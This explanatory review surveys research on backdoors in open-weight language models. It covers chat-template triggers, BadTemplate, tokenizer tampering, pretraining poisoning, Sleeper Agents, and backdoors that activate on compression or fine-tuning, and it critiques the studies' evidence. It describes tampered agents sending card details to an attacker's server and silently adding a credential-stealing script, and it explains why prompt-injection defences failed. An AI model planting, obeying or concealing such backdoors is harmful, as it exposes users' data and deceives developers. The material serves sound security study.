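One model was not enough to show how general the problem was. In *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (2026), Fogel recounts meeting Omer Hofman of Fujitsu Research of Europe at a security conference, after which their teams built a larger study together. The study's first version, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, covered false answers and inserted links. The later version added agents, and the rest of this account follows that version.

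The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from about one billion to 72 billion parameters. For a conversation m, an original template T, a trigger τ and a hidden instruction π, the tampered template T′ works like this:

- if the user's latest message contains τ, T′(m) is π followed by T(m);
- otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The hidden instruction comes before anything the operator wrote. The triggers were ordinary phrases a user might type, so the attacker doesn't have to be present or influence the user.

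The experiments tested each model with the original and the tampered template, both with and without the trigger phrase in the question. This design separates the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase. In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers, and each model answered 500 factual questions in each of the four conditions.

Mean accuracy fell from 0.896 with the original template and no trigger to 0.148 with the tampered template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by only 0.017 on average. The largest change was 0.060, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

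| Family | Accuracy under attack, by model |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 19.2%; 3B: 10.2%; 8B: 7.2%; 70B: 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 17.2%; 7B: 9.8%; 72B: 2.0% |
| Qwen3 | 4B: 67.6%; 8B: 29.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 11.0%; 9B: 5.2%; 27B: 4.6% |
| Mistral | 7B: 2.6%; 8B: 29.2% |
| Phi | 3.1-mini: 17.0%; 4-mini: 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: 4.4% |
| Aya Expanse | 8B: 6.6% |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the original template correctly said the priesthood. Under attack, it said his father wanted him to become a doctor. Fogel and colleagues report that fluent, confident errors like this were the consistent pattern, though the accuracy score does not separate them from refusals or garbled replies.

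Without the trigger, the tampered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the lack of change was largely guaranteed. Any difference in the answers must come from measurement noise. Someone who tries out a model before using it will therefore notice nothing unless the trigger happens to come up.

### Inserted links

In the second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a link to an address standing in for an attacker's site. No model did this without the full attack. With it, the average success rate was about 90% for a visible link, 81% for a link hidden in the part of a web page that browsers don't display, and 67% for an encoded link. Fogel's 2026 post mentions rates above 90%, but only the visible links reached that level.

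Results varied a lot by model. The smallest Llama produced the visible link in 39% of trials, and nine of the 18 models produced it every time. Rates for encoded links ranged from zero for the 8B Llama to 100% for three models.

The encoded-link figures are probably less precise than they look. The researchers report 100 trials per model, but all 18 rates are multiples of 20%. That would be very unlikely with 100 independent questions, but it would make sense if the results came from about five distinct ones. The hidden-link rates are all multiples of 5%, which raises the same doubt less strongly. The contrast with zero is still clear, but differences between models in these two tests may mean little.

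The researchers ran all 18 models on llama.cpp and repeated the tests with three of them on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy under attack stayed between 2% and 10% in every combination, and the link rates differed from those on llama.cpp by about four percentage points on average. This consistency is expected because all four engines run the template and pass its output to the model. Switching to another engine gives no protection if it uses the same template.

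### What happened to agents

Fogel and colleagues also tested three models as agents on two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles banking, office work, Slack messages and travel, and the attacker wants it to do something the user didn't ask for, such as send money to the wrong account. Agent Security Bench gives agents in ten professional roles a set of legitimate tools and one malicious tool, which the attacker wants them to use. The attack text normally reaches the agent from outside, for example in an email, but in these tests it came from the chat template.

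| Model | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: user's task completed, normally → under attack | Agent Security Bench: attack success, normally → under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 35.0% → 15.7% | 1.7% → 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 54.4% → 34.0% | 17.2% → 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 58.2% → 42.7% | 6.2% → 15.8% |

Without the trigger, the attacker's goal was met in at most 0.8% of AgentDojo runs. GPT-OSS-20B selected the hostile tool fairly often even with the original template, and the attack roughly doubled that rate.

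The study reports 3,868 episodes, 2,268 on AgentDojo and 1,600 on Agent Security Bench. That matches 567 and 400 cases, each run in four conditions, which would cover only one model, so the total for all three models is probably higher.

In these tests, all three models completed fewer of the user's tasks when the backdoor fired, because some of their actions served the attacker instead. A user might notice that the agent had become less reliable, but probably wouldn't know why.

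Qwen3-8B had a low rate on AgentDojo, 0.192. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it acts. Fogel and colleagues read the records of the failed attacks and found three main causes. In about 46% of the failed attacks, the reasoning dealt only with the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. In 28%, the model reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, so it took no action. In 15%, it tried to carry out the attack but got the attacker's account number wrong.

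Qwen rarely refused, and in every successful attack its reasoning acknowledged the hidden instruction and gave it priority. The researchers call the attack's low success rate a side effect of how the model reasons, not a safety property. That is clearly right for the second and third causes, which a longer allowance or a luckier guess would remove. Overlooking the instruction did protect the user in those runs, though not by design. The comparison is also uneven because the other two models received the attack in a more ready-made form. The researchers expect that form would bring Qwen's rate much closer to theirs, but they did not test it.

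### A shopping agent and a coding agent

Fogel and colleagues also staged two attacks on popular agent programs, using their own servers as the attacker's. The first used Browser Use, which operates a web browser, with a tampered copy of Qwen3-14B. The agent had to buy two items from a mock shop with a made-up payment card. The checkout form triggered the attack, so it didn't depend on the user's wording. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, email address, postal address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials with a task that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

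The second attack used OpenHands, a software development platform, with a tampered copy of CodeScout-14B. The agent built a web application, and the developer then made a routine follow-up request that contained the trigger. In all five trials, the agent did the requested work but also added a script from the researchers' server to the application, which it did not mention in its explanation. When someone opened the application, the script collected login data, including a token that gave access to the developer's programming environment. Five trials without the trigger produced clean applications.

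These trials prove the attacks are possible with unmodified agent software, but there were too few to show precisely how often the attacks would succeed. By the method the researchers use for their larger experiments, four successes in four trials are consistent with any true success rate above about 51%, and five in five with any rate above about 57%. The OpenHands case also shows that the harm can reach people who never used the model, because the script ran in the browsers of visitors to the application.

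### Why defences against prompt injection did not help

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. Most defences try to separate that material from trusted instructions. They may put markers around outside text to show that it is only data, or repeat the user's request after each piece of it.

The tampered template puts its instruction on the trusted side of that division. The instruction is already in the system message when the agent begins its task, and the defences don't alter that message. On AgentDojo, marking outside text made no measurable difference. On Agent Security Bench, one method of marking text lowered Mistral-8B's attack rate from 83.0% to 78.7%, and repeating the request lowered it to 82.0%. Filters that inspect the user's message before it reaches the engine also miss the instruction,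 because the template hasn't added it yet.

One defence, which warns the model to disregard instructions other than the user's own, did lower the rate substantially, cutting Mistral-8B's attack rate to 36.2%. But the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks, even when it wasn't under attack. Fogel and colleagues explain that the warning suppressed instruction-following in general. The model could not tell which system instruction was hostile. The same defence reduced GPT-OSS-20B's rate from 33.5% to 23.5% and made no clear difference to Qwen3-8B's.

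None of the tested defences was both effective and usable. The claim in the paper's summary that the attack bypassed all of them is too strong, given the drop for Mistral-8B. The researchers suggest comparing the template with the publisher's original instead, since hub scanners did not flag their files.

### BadTemplate

Wang and colleagues, at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, published a similar attack, BadTemplate, in February 2026. In the study by Fogel and colleagues, the template looks for the trigger and adds the instruction only when it finds it. BadTemplate adds an instruction to every conversation to misclassify a text if it contains the trigger. The model therefore has to detect the trigger, and a person who looked at the formatted text would see the instruction every time.

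The researchers tested this on five classification tasks with six open-weight models. They also tested three models that they treated as closed, putting the same instruction directly in the system prompt because only the provider can change a closed model's template. Those results show how the models respond to the instruction, but not an attack that an outsider could carry out on the provider's service.

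The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, when the trigger was a single word. The first row shows the rate without an attack, which isn't zero because some test texts already belonged to the attacker's chosen category.

| Model | Film reviews | Spam | News topics | Encyclopedia topics | Product reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 36 |
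| Llama-3.1-8B | 89 | 99 | 77 | 35 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 95 | 96 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 100 | 74 | 78 | 57 | 47 |
| Mistral-Small | 100 | 100 | 49 | 34 | 17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47 | 65 | 79 | 55 | 31 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Results on the open-weight models vary much more than the advertised "up to 100%" suggests. The attack had no effect on Mistral-Small for product reviews or on Phi-3.5-mini for film reviews. Accuracy on texts without the trigger mostly held up, but Mistral-Small's accuracy at detecting spam fell from 77% to 52%, about the same as guessing. An instruction that is always present can interfere with normal work, a risk that the conditional template avoids.

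Further tests on the 70B Llama support the idea that position matters. The hidden instruction worked better in the system message than in the user's message on all five tasks. The attack was weakest when the trigger word was in the middle of the text, presumably because the model was less likely to detect it there.

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge whether their templates contained harmful instructions. Given five attempts at each template, it flagged only five of the 40 tampered ones even once, and it flagged none of the clean ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the test does not show how well a current one would do.

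### Are more obedient models at greater risk?

Both teams argue that the attack gets stronger as models get better at following instructions, and Fogel and colleagues conclude that deploying a more capable model will amplify the risk.

The idea is plausible, because a hidden instruction does nothing unless the model follows it. In the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, the larger models also lost more accuracy under attack. But larger models differ in many ways, and may, for example, be better at producing believable errors.

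Other results from the same study don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-8B kept 29.6% accuracy under attack, three times as much as the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-OSS-20B was easier to hijack than Mistral-8B on AgentDojo but much harder on Agent Security Bench, so how obedient each model is overall cannot explain both results.

Another weakness is that Fogel and colleagues cite SORRY-Bench scores as a measure of instruction-following, but that benchmark tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. A model can follow ordinary instructions very well and still refuse unsafe ones. The table they cite for the comparison lists refusal rates from their experiment with protective templates, so readers can't use it to check the correlation.

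Wang and colleagues base their version of the explanation on the near-perfect rates for the three closed models, and they call it speculation. Those models also differed from the open ones in size and training. The researchers ran the three largest open models in a compressed form, which could have weakened them.

Fogel and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. Neither team ran the proper test, which would be to change only how closely one model follows system instructions and then repeat the attack. The newest of the 18 models are from 2025, and a current model might be quicker to obey a hidden instruction or quicker to recognise it as hostile. The experiments support a more modest claim, that a model which follows its operator's instructions well enough to be useful will often follow an attacker's instructions if they arrive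 in the same place.

### Changing the tokenizer

A model learns its behaviour with one particular tokenizer vocabulary, a list that pairs pieces of text with numbers. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* points out that common loading software doesn't check whether each piece of text still has its original number. The list is a readable text file, which makes it far easier to edit than the weights.

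A change to the tokenizer can corrupt the model's input or its output. If it affects how text becomes numbers, the model receives something other than what the user wrote. In NVIDIA's illustration, a request to deny access to unauthorised users reaches the model as a request to allow it. If the change affects how numbers become text, the user may see a wrong answer even though the model produced the right one. NVIDIA adds that a log of the text alone may not reveal the cause, so investigators would also need a record of the token numbers.

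The most serious published demonstrations alter the model's output. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report for the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed a single entry in the list for each of three attacks. The first made web addresses that the model wrote lead through an attacker's server. The second turned a harmless request to list files into a command to delete one. The third added a second request to each tool request, which sent passwords and access keys from the test machine to the attacker. According to Divyanshu, the method works with models in the safetensors, GGUF and ONNX formats. It also survives further training, which does not rebuild the list.

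These attacks can work even if the model ignores hidden instructions, as Qwen3-8B often did, because the tokenizer turns the model's output numbers into different text. But the change has no separate trigger and takes effect wherever the altered entry occurs, so an attacker who alters a common piece of text risks discovery in ordinary use. Divyanshu gives no success rates or numbers of trials, so it is unclear how often the altered output would break a tool or look odd to a user.

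The fullest measurements are from 2023 and concern much older models. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues altered the tokenizers of models such as BERT and GPT-2, which people used for narrow jobs like labelling text. One method swapped the entries for positive and negative words, so that a model would misjudge the tone of a review. It succeeded in 78% to 87% of cases and lowered the models' scores on ordinary text by less than one point on average. A second method, which added extra words around a trigger, succeeded in 70% to 97% of cases and lowered scores by around three points.

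Huang and colleagues also report a 100% success rate at hiding names from models that look for names in text. Success was almost guaranteed, because the altered tokenizer replaced the name before the model saw it. Some of the tests were probably also small. On one of the two review datasets, every success rate is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests only 32 sentences contained a trigger.

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower danger for people who combine models. Some developers copy tokens from one model, the donor, into another, the base. A common kind of tool approximates the donor's token x as a mixture of tokens that both models share, x ≈ Φ_dᵀβ, where Φ_d holds the donor's versions of the shared tokens and β holds the proportions. It then applies the same proportions to the base model's versions, Φ_bᵀβ. A token that is harmless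 in the donor can become very prominent in the base.

The researchers added one such token to a donor and measured how often the attacker's chosen text appeared in each model's output. They tried 20 pairs of small models. In ten pairs, the text appeared in at least half of the base model's answers on one or more sets of questions, and in no more than 5% of the donor's. The text could be gibberish, an insult or a covert tag, but the study did not test attacks on tools. The attack adds a row of numbers to the donor's weights, so the weights are not strictly clean.

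Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that a changed tokenizer may also split the same text into two or three times as many tokens, which raises computing costs and leaves less room for the conversation. This can happen by mistake or through an attack.

There is little evidence on tokenizer attacks against current chat models. No tokenizer study matches the 18-model study, which used four conditions and hundreds of questions per model. The attack is possible, because changing a tokenizer entry reliably changes the text, but nobody has measured how long an attacker could go unnoticed. A tokenizer that differs from the publisher's should arouse more suspicion than a template that does, because people who repost a model often have good reasons to repair its template but seldom need to change what its tokens mean.

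## Can the weights themselves hide a trigger?

Yes, training can make a model misbehave only when a particular condition holds, even if every template, tokenizer and code file matches the publisher's original. Researchers have built many such models. The condition is often a phrase in the input, but it can also be something the user does to the model, such as compressing it to fit on a laptop.

### How training ties a behaviour to a condition

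Training software gives a model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Over many examples, the model learns to rely on whatever in the input best predicts the desired output. If every example with a certain feature has an unusual answer, and all the others have ordinary answers, the model learns to give the unusual answer when that feature appears. The ordinary examples keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

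*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a hidden trigger in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Some training images showed a digit from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and were labelled 7. The rest were labelled correctly. The trained network classified 60.5% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7, although no training image showed those digits with a patch in that corner. Without the patch, it made this mistake at most 0.3% of the time, so a test on ordinary images would not have revealed the trigger.

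Language models can learn conditions just as narrow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The model still refused without the trigger, and mostly refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced it. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

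### Why reading the weights does not help

A chat template that waits for a phrase has to contain the phrase and a condition, and anyone who opens the file can find both. The weights contain neither. A network consists of units called neurons, each of which calculates something like

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are numbers from the previous layer, the w's and b are learned weights, and f is a simple fixed function. Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, list what they found in one randomly chosen neuron of an image classifier. It had 2,048 weights, 1,001 of them negative and 1,047 positive, all between −0.0258 and 0.0286. Nothing in such a list indicates what the neuron responds to.

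A language model has billions of weights. A learned behaviour usually depends on many of them together, and the same weights also help produce ordinary answers. Without specialised detection methods, a tester can only find out what the weights do by running the model on an input and looking at the output. Such tests will probably miss the trigger, as with a tampered template.

### What safety training left in place

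Developers usually follow the main training with safety training, which might be expected to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). According to a 2025 survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, they gave language models dormant backdoors and then applied three standard methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer; and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

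The backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The bad behaviour then disappeared from the tests, but anyone who knew the trigger could still set it off, so the models looked safer than they were.

This fits how training works, since safety examples that lack the trigger do little to change what the model does when the trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their results show that a backdoor can survive safety training, not that any released model has one. Souly and colleagues describe the evidence on whether backdoors survive as inconclusive. They note that *Sleeper Agents* found backdoors more persistent in larger models, but that its backdoors did not come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

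### How many poisoned documents are enough?

An attacker may not need any control over training. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can post, so an honest publisher could train a backdoor into a model without knowing it. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to supply a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount for a large model.

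Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. To make the backdoor work, 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

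Souly and colleagues tested a trigger that made the model write gibberish. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and it would be more of a nuisance than a danger to most users. They measured it by perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

In two further experiments with other behaviours, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family switched from English to German after the trigger. The other used the Llama model that complied with harmful requests, and the researchers repeated it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

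These results do not show that 250 web pages could put a dangerous backdoor in a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because larger models train on more text, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same few documents. That conclusion is reasonable for the sizes they tested, but Kimi K3 is more than 200 times larger than their largest model.

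The fixed number may not apply to every kind of poisoning either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attack on a model's attitudes in which the share of poisoned examples mattered. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. That comparison alone doesn't rule out a fixed number, because 2,000 poisoned examples may already have been more than enough.

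### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which a backdoor hardly appeared until they added clean data, which one might expect to weaken the backdoor or have no effect. The table shows how often each model produced the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Behaviour | Poisoned examples without the matching clean data | With matching clean data |
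| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers, roughly those showing harmful values | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digit classifier misreads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the first case, the poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers that contained no German. A copy of the model had written them while instructed to answer in German, and each request for a list included the same first name, which served as the trigger. The clean examples were 100,000 similar lists, written without the name or the instruction. A model trained on both sets answered in German when a user gave that name, and never did so for other names. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on 20 times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers.

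Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the task of continuing a list always occurs together with the name, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. The task is the more prominent feature, and training links German mostly to that. Ordinary chats don't involve lists of numbers, so no German appears. The clean lists then break the link with the task and leave the name as the only good predictor. They express this in a simple statistical model:

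L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here L is the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out, nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% means little, but the formula reproduces the general pattern.

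This does not explain every result. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned to answer in German without any clean data once there were enough poisoned examples. The effect also depends on the kind of clean data. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean lists. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small models and mostly a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The one harmful behaviour in the table rose by only nine percentage points.

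The finding matters most to people who train models on data from several sources. Someone who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. People who download the finished model rarely see the training data.

### Behaviour that appears after compression

Quantizing a model rounds each weight to a value on a coarser scale. With steps of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantized model, and Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that these originals can behave differently. This lets an attacker publish a model that behaves well until somebody quantizes it. Quantization is the trigger, so the attack needs no special phrase in the input.

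Researchers have since shown that other changes to a model can also act as the trigger. The table shows the rate of the unwanted behaviour before and after each change.

| Study | Change to the model | Unwanted behaviour | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) | 8-bit compression | insecure code | 17.4% | over 97% |
| Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap* | GGUF compression, five types | insecure code | up to 0.3% | 80.0% to 86.5% |
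| Dardini and colleagues | 8-bit or 4-bit compression | friend and foe swapped in translations | 0% | up to 85.0% |
| Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One* | 13 kinds of compression, pruning and merging | three behaviours, including compliance with unsafe requests | up to 6% | at least 20% in 137 of 156 tests |
| Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps* | fine-tuning on four harmless datasets | inserted advertising | 0.3% | 0.1% to 65.3% |

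A malicious model can look more secure than the original before compression. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the original Llama-3.1-8B wrote code without detectable vulnerabilities 71.5% of the time. The tampered versions did so at least 99.7% of the time at full precision, which would appeal to anyone who wanted secure code.

Dardini and colleagues studied models that translated military messages from English into Ukrainian. After compression, the models often turned enemies into allies or allies into enemies. The messages were synthetic, which the researchers caution may have made the errors easier to learn. The attack did not transfer consistently between compression methods, and the number of bits alone did not predict whether it would work.

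*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) extended the idea to pruning, which removes weights that seem to contribute little. Zhan and colleagues then built models that changed behaviour after compression, pruning or merging (combining the weights of two or more models). One of their three target behaviours was itself a backdoor with a trigger phrase. The phrase had almost no effect on the published model and activated the backdoor only after someone changed the weights in one of these ways.

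The count of 137 successes in 156 tests uses a low threshold, since an attack counted as a success if it worked a fifth of the time. With a widely used 4-bit GGUF type, the attack worked 10% to 92% of the time on the two main models, depending on the model and the behaviour. In a test with another compression method, 8-bit compression produced the unwanted behaviour in only 3% of answers. The tampered Llama models also lost about 9% of their benchmark performance in two of the three scenarios, which a user might notice by comparing them with the original.

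### Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

Gloaguen and colleagues tampered with models so that fine-tuning would trigger harmful behaviour, even when the training data was harmless. Many users who fine-tune a downloaded model would reasonably assume that their own data had caused the change. A tampered Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests 3.1% of the time as published, and between 55.5% and 94.7% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless datasets. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident, and an untampered copy complied between 11.0% and 42.7% of the time after fine-tuning.

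The advertising attack appears sensitive to the user's fine-tuning choices, although the researchers call it remarkably robust to them. With the default settings, a tampered Llama-3.2-1B inserted the advertisement in 12.7% to 43.6% of answers, depending on the dataset. Changing the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is, reduced that share to below 5%, and using a popular lightweight fine-tuning method reduced it to below 9%. Fine-tuning on a general-purpose dataset similar to the one the attackers had used did not activate the attack at all. The researchers only had enough computing power to test models of up to three billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on larger ones.

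An ordinary planted trigger may also survive the user's fine-tuning. Cui, Han and colleagues note in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that researchers have rarely examined this.

### Why this matters for repackaged models

Volunteers commonly do GGUF conversions because, as Egashira and colleagues point out, the more elaborate methods need a lot of computing power. If an attacker publishes a full-precision model that passes every safety test but misbehaves once converted to a smaller GGUF version, a volunteer could convert it correctly and still pass a malicious file to thousands of people. Anyone who repeats the conversion to check it will get the same malicious file.

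The safety results on the original model page are then accurate but describe a model that few people run. Zhan and colleagues therefore urge people to test a model in the form they will use, and Dardini and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Gloaguen and colleagues give similar advice for fine-tuning, because a user who checks only the new skill could miss the advertising. Testing the final form would expose behaviour that the compression or fine-tuning switches on for every user, but it would probably still miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger phrase.

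A dishonest repackager could more simply train a trigger into a clean model and then quantize it. Quantizing changes the weights anyway, so comparing the file with the original would not reveal the trigger.

The compression attacks work only if someone has prepared the full-precision weights for them, so an honest conversion of untampered weights does not create a planted backdoor. The danger is therefore greatest when the full-precision model comes from an unknown fine-tuner or from a publisher whose account someone has hijacked. Most of these studies share authors at ETH Zurich, and researchers built all the malicious models in them.

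### Malware stored as data

People sometimes cite EvilModel as proof that weights can attack a computer. Wang and colleagues overwrote neurons in an image classifier with pieces of malware. They changed most of the bits in each weight, while earlier methods had changed only the least significant bits, the ones Düzgün's summary mentions. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB model, which lost less than 1% of its accuracy, and none of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-checking site, flagged it.

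But running the model does not run the malware, because the model only uses the altered weights as numbers to multiply. Another program, already on the victim's machine, has to extract the pieces, reassemble them and start the result. Quantizing the model activates the compression attacks, but it would probably destroy this malware, because the extraction depends on exact bytes.

### Backdoors in the computation graph

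A computation graph specifies the operations that turn a model's input into its output, and which of them use the weights. Some file formats, such as ONNX, store the graph alongside the weights. An attacker can add operations to the graph that detect a trigger and change the output, without retraining the weights.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor in a model's architecture can survive retraining from scratch. Retraining replaces all the weights, so it would remove a backdoor that exists only there. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) bypassed a language model's safeguards by changing the model's computational graph. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), an article for HiddenLayer, adds that such a backdoor persists through fine-tuning and conversion from one graph format to another.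 HiddenLayer developed the technique and sells protection against such attacks, so an independent test would be useful.

A person can inspect a model's graph, unlike its weights, though not easily. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added section. An attacker can add such a section through remote code, but not through GGUF files or safetensors models that need no remote code, because those leave the graph to the loading software.

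### Sensitivities that nobody may have planned

Certain words in a prompt can also make a model write less secure code even if nobody planted a trigger. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. With a neutral system prompt, 19% of its code had serious vulnerabilities. When the testers added to the prompt that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code.

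CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and repeated each combination five times. Each description therefore got 250 answers, and the rise for Tibet amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable programs. With so many descriptions, a difference of that size could arise by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several differences were statistically significant but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The significant differences cluster around topics sensitive to the Chinese government, which is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

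CrowdStrike does not know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the government's political line may have given these words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. The pattern also differs from most of the planted backdoors in this section, which rarely activate without the trigger, and many of which work most of the time with it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote plenty of vulnerable code with or without these words. But a weak or badly made backdoor could produce a similar pattern, and the weights contain no record of what their developers intended.

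## Can a trigger hidden in the weights be found?

Testers usually judge a model by giving it prompts and reading its answers. This works badly for backdoors, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every million realistic prompts. The chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 random tests is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

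or about 1%. A 95% chance would take about three million tests. The testers would also have to notice the bad behaviour, which is hard if it is a subtle flaw in some code. And an attacker can choose a phrase that nobody would type by accident, which even three million realistic prompts would probably miss.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can feed it any tokens, including fragments of a conversation that a chat window would not allow. They can also see the probability of every next token, read the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), and compare its weights with those of other models. With this access, researchers have recovered many of the triggers they planted for testing, mostly short fixed phrases that produce a fixed reply. They have had less success with triggers that are topics or styles, and no method finds every backdoor.

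Ordinary tests also miss behaviour that only fine-tuning activates. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty. After a single training step on harmless data, the models answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have unlearned, and lied.

### Searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour

One approach is to choose a bad behaviour and search for words that cause it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models, which they built from six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

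Three of the tested methods are gradient-based. A typical one starts with a few arbitrary tokens, calculates which replacements would make the bad behaviour more likely, swaps in a promising one, and repeats. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are text that gets past a model's safety training and is unrelated to the backdoor.

A simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

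Their conclusion that this look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective" is too strong, because they put the trigger into the pool of candidates themselves and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real auditor would know neither the trigger nor its position. A random pool of that size covers only about 16% of a vocabulary as large as Qwen3-8B's, and testing every pair of tokens from that vocabulary would take 23 billion trials.

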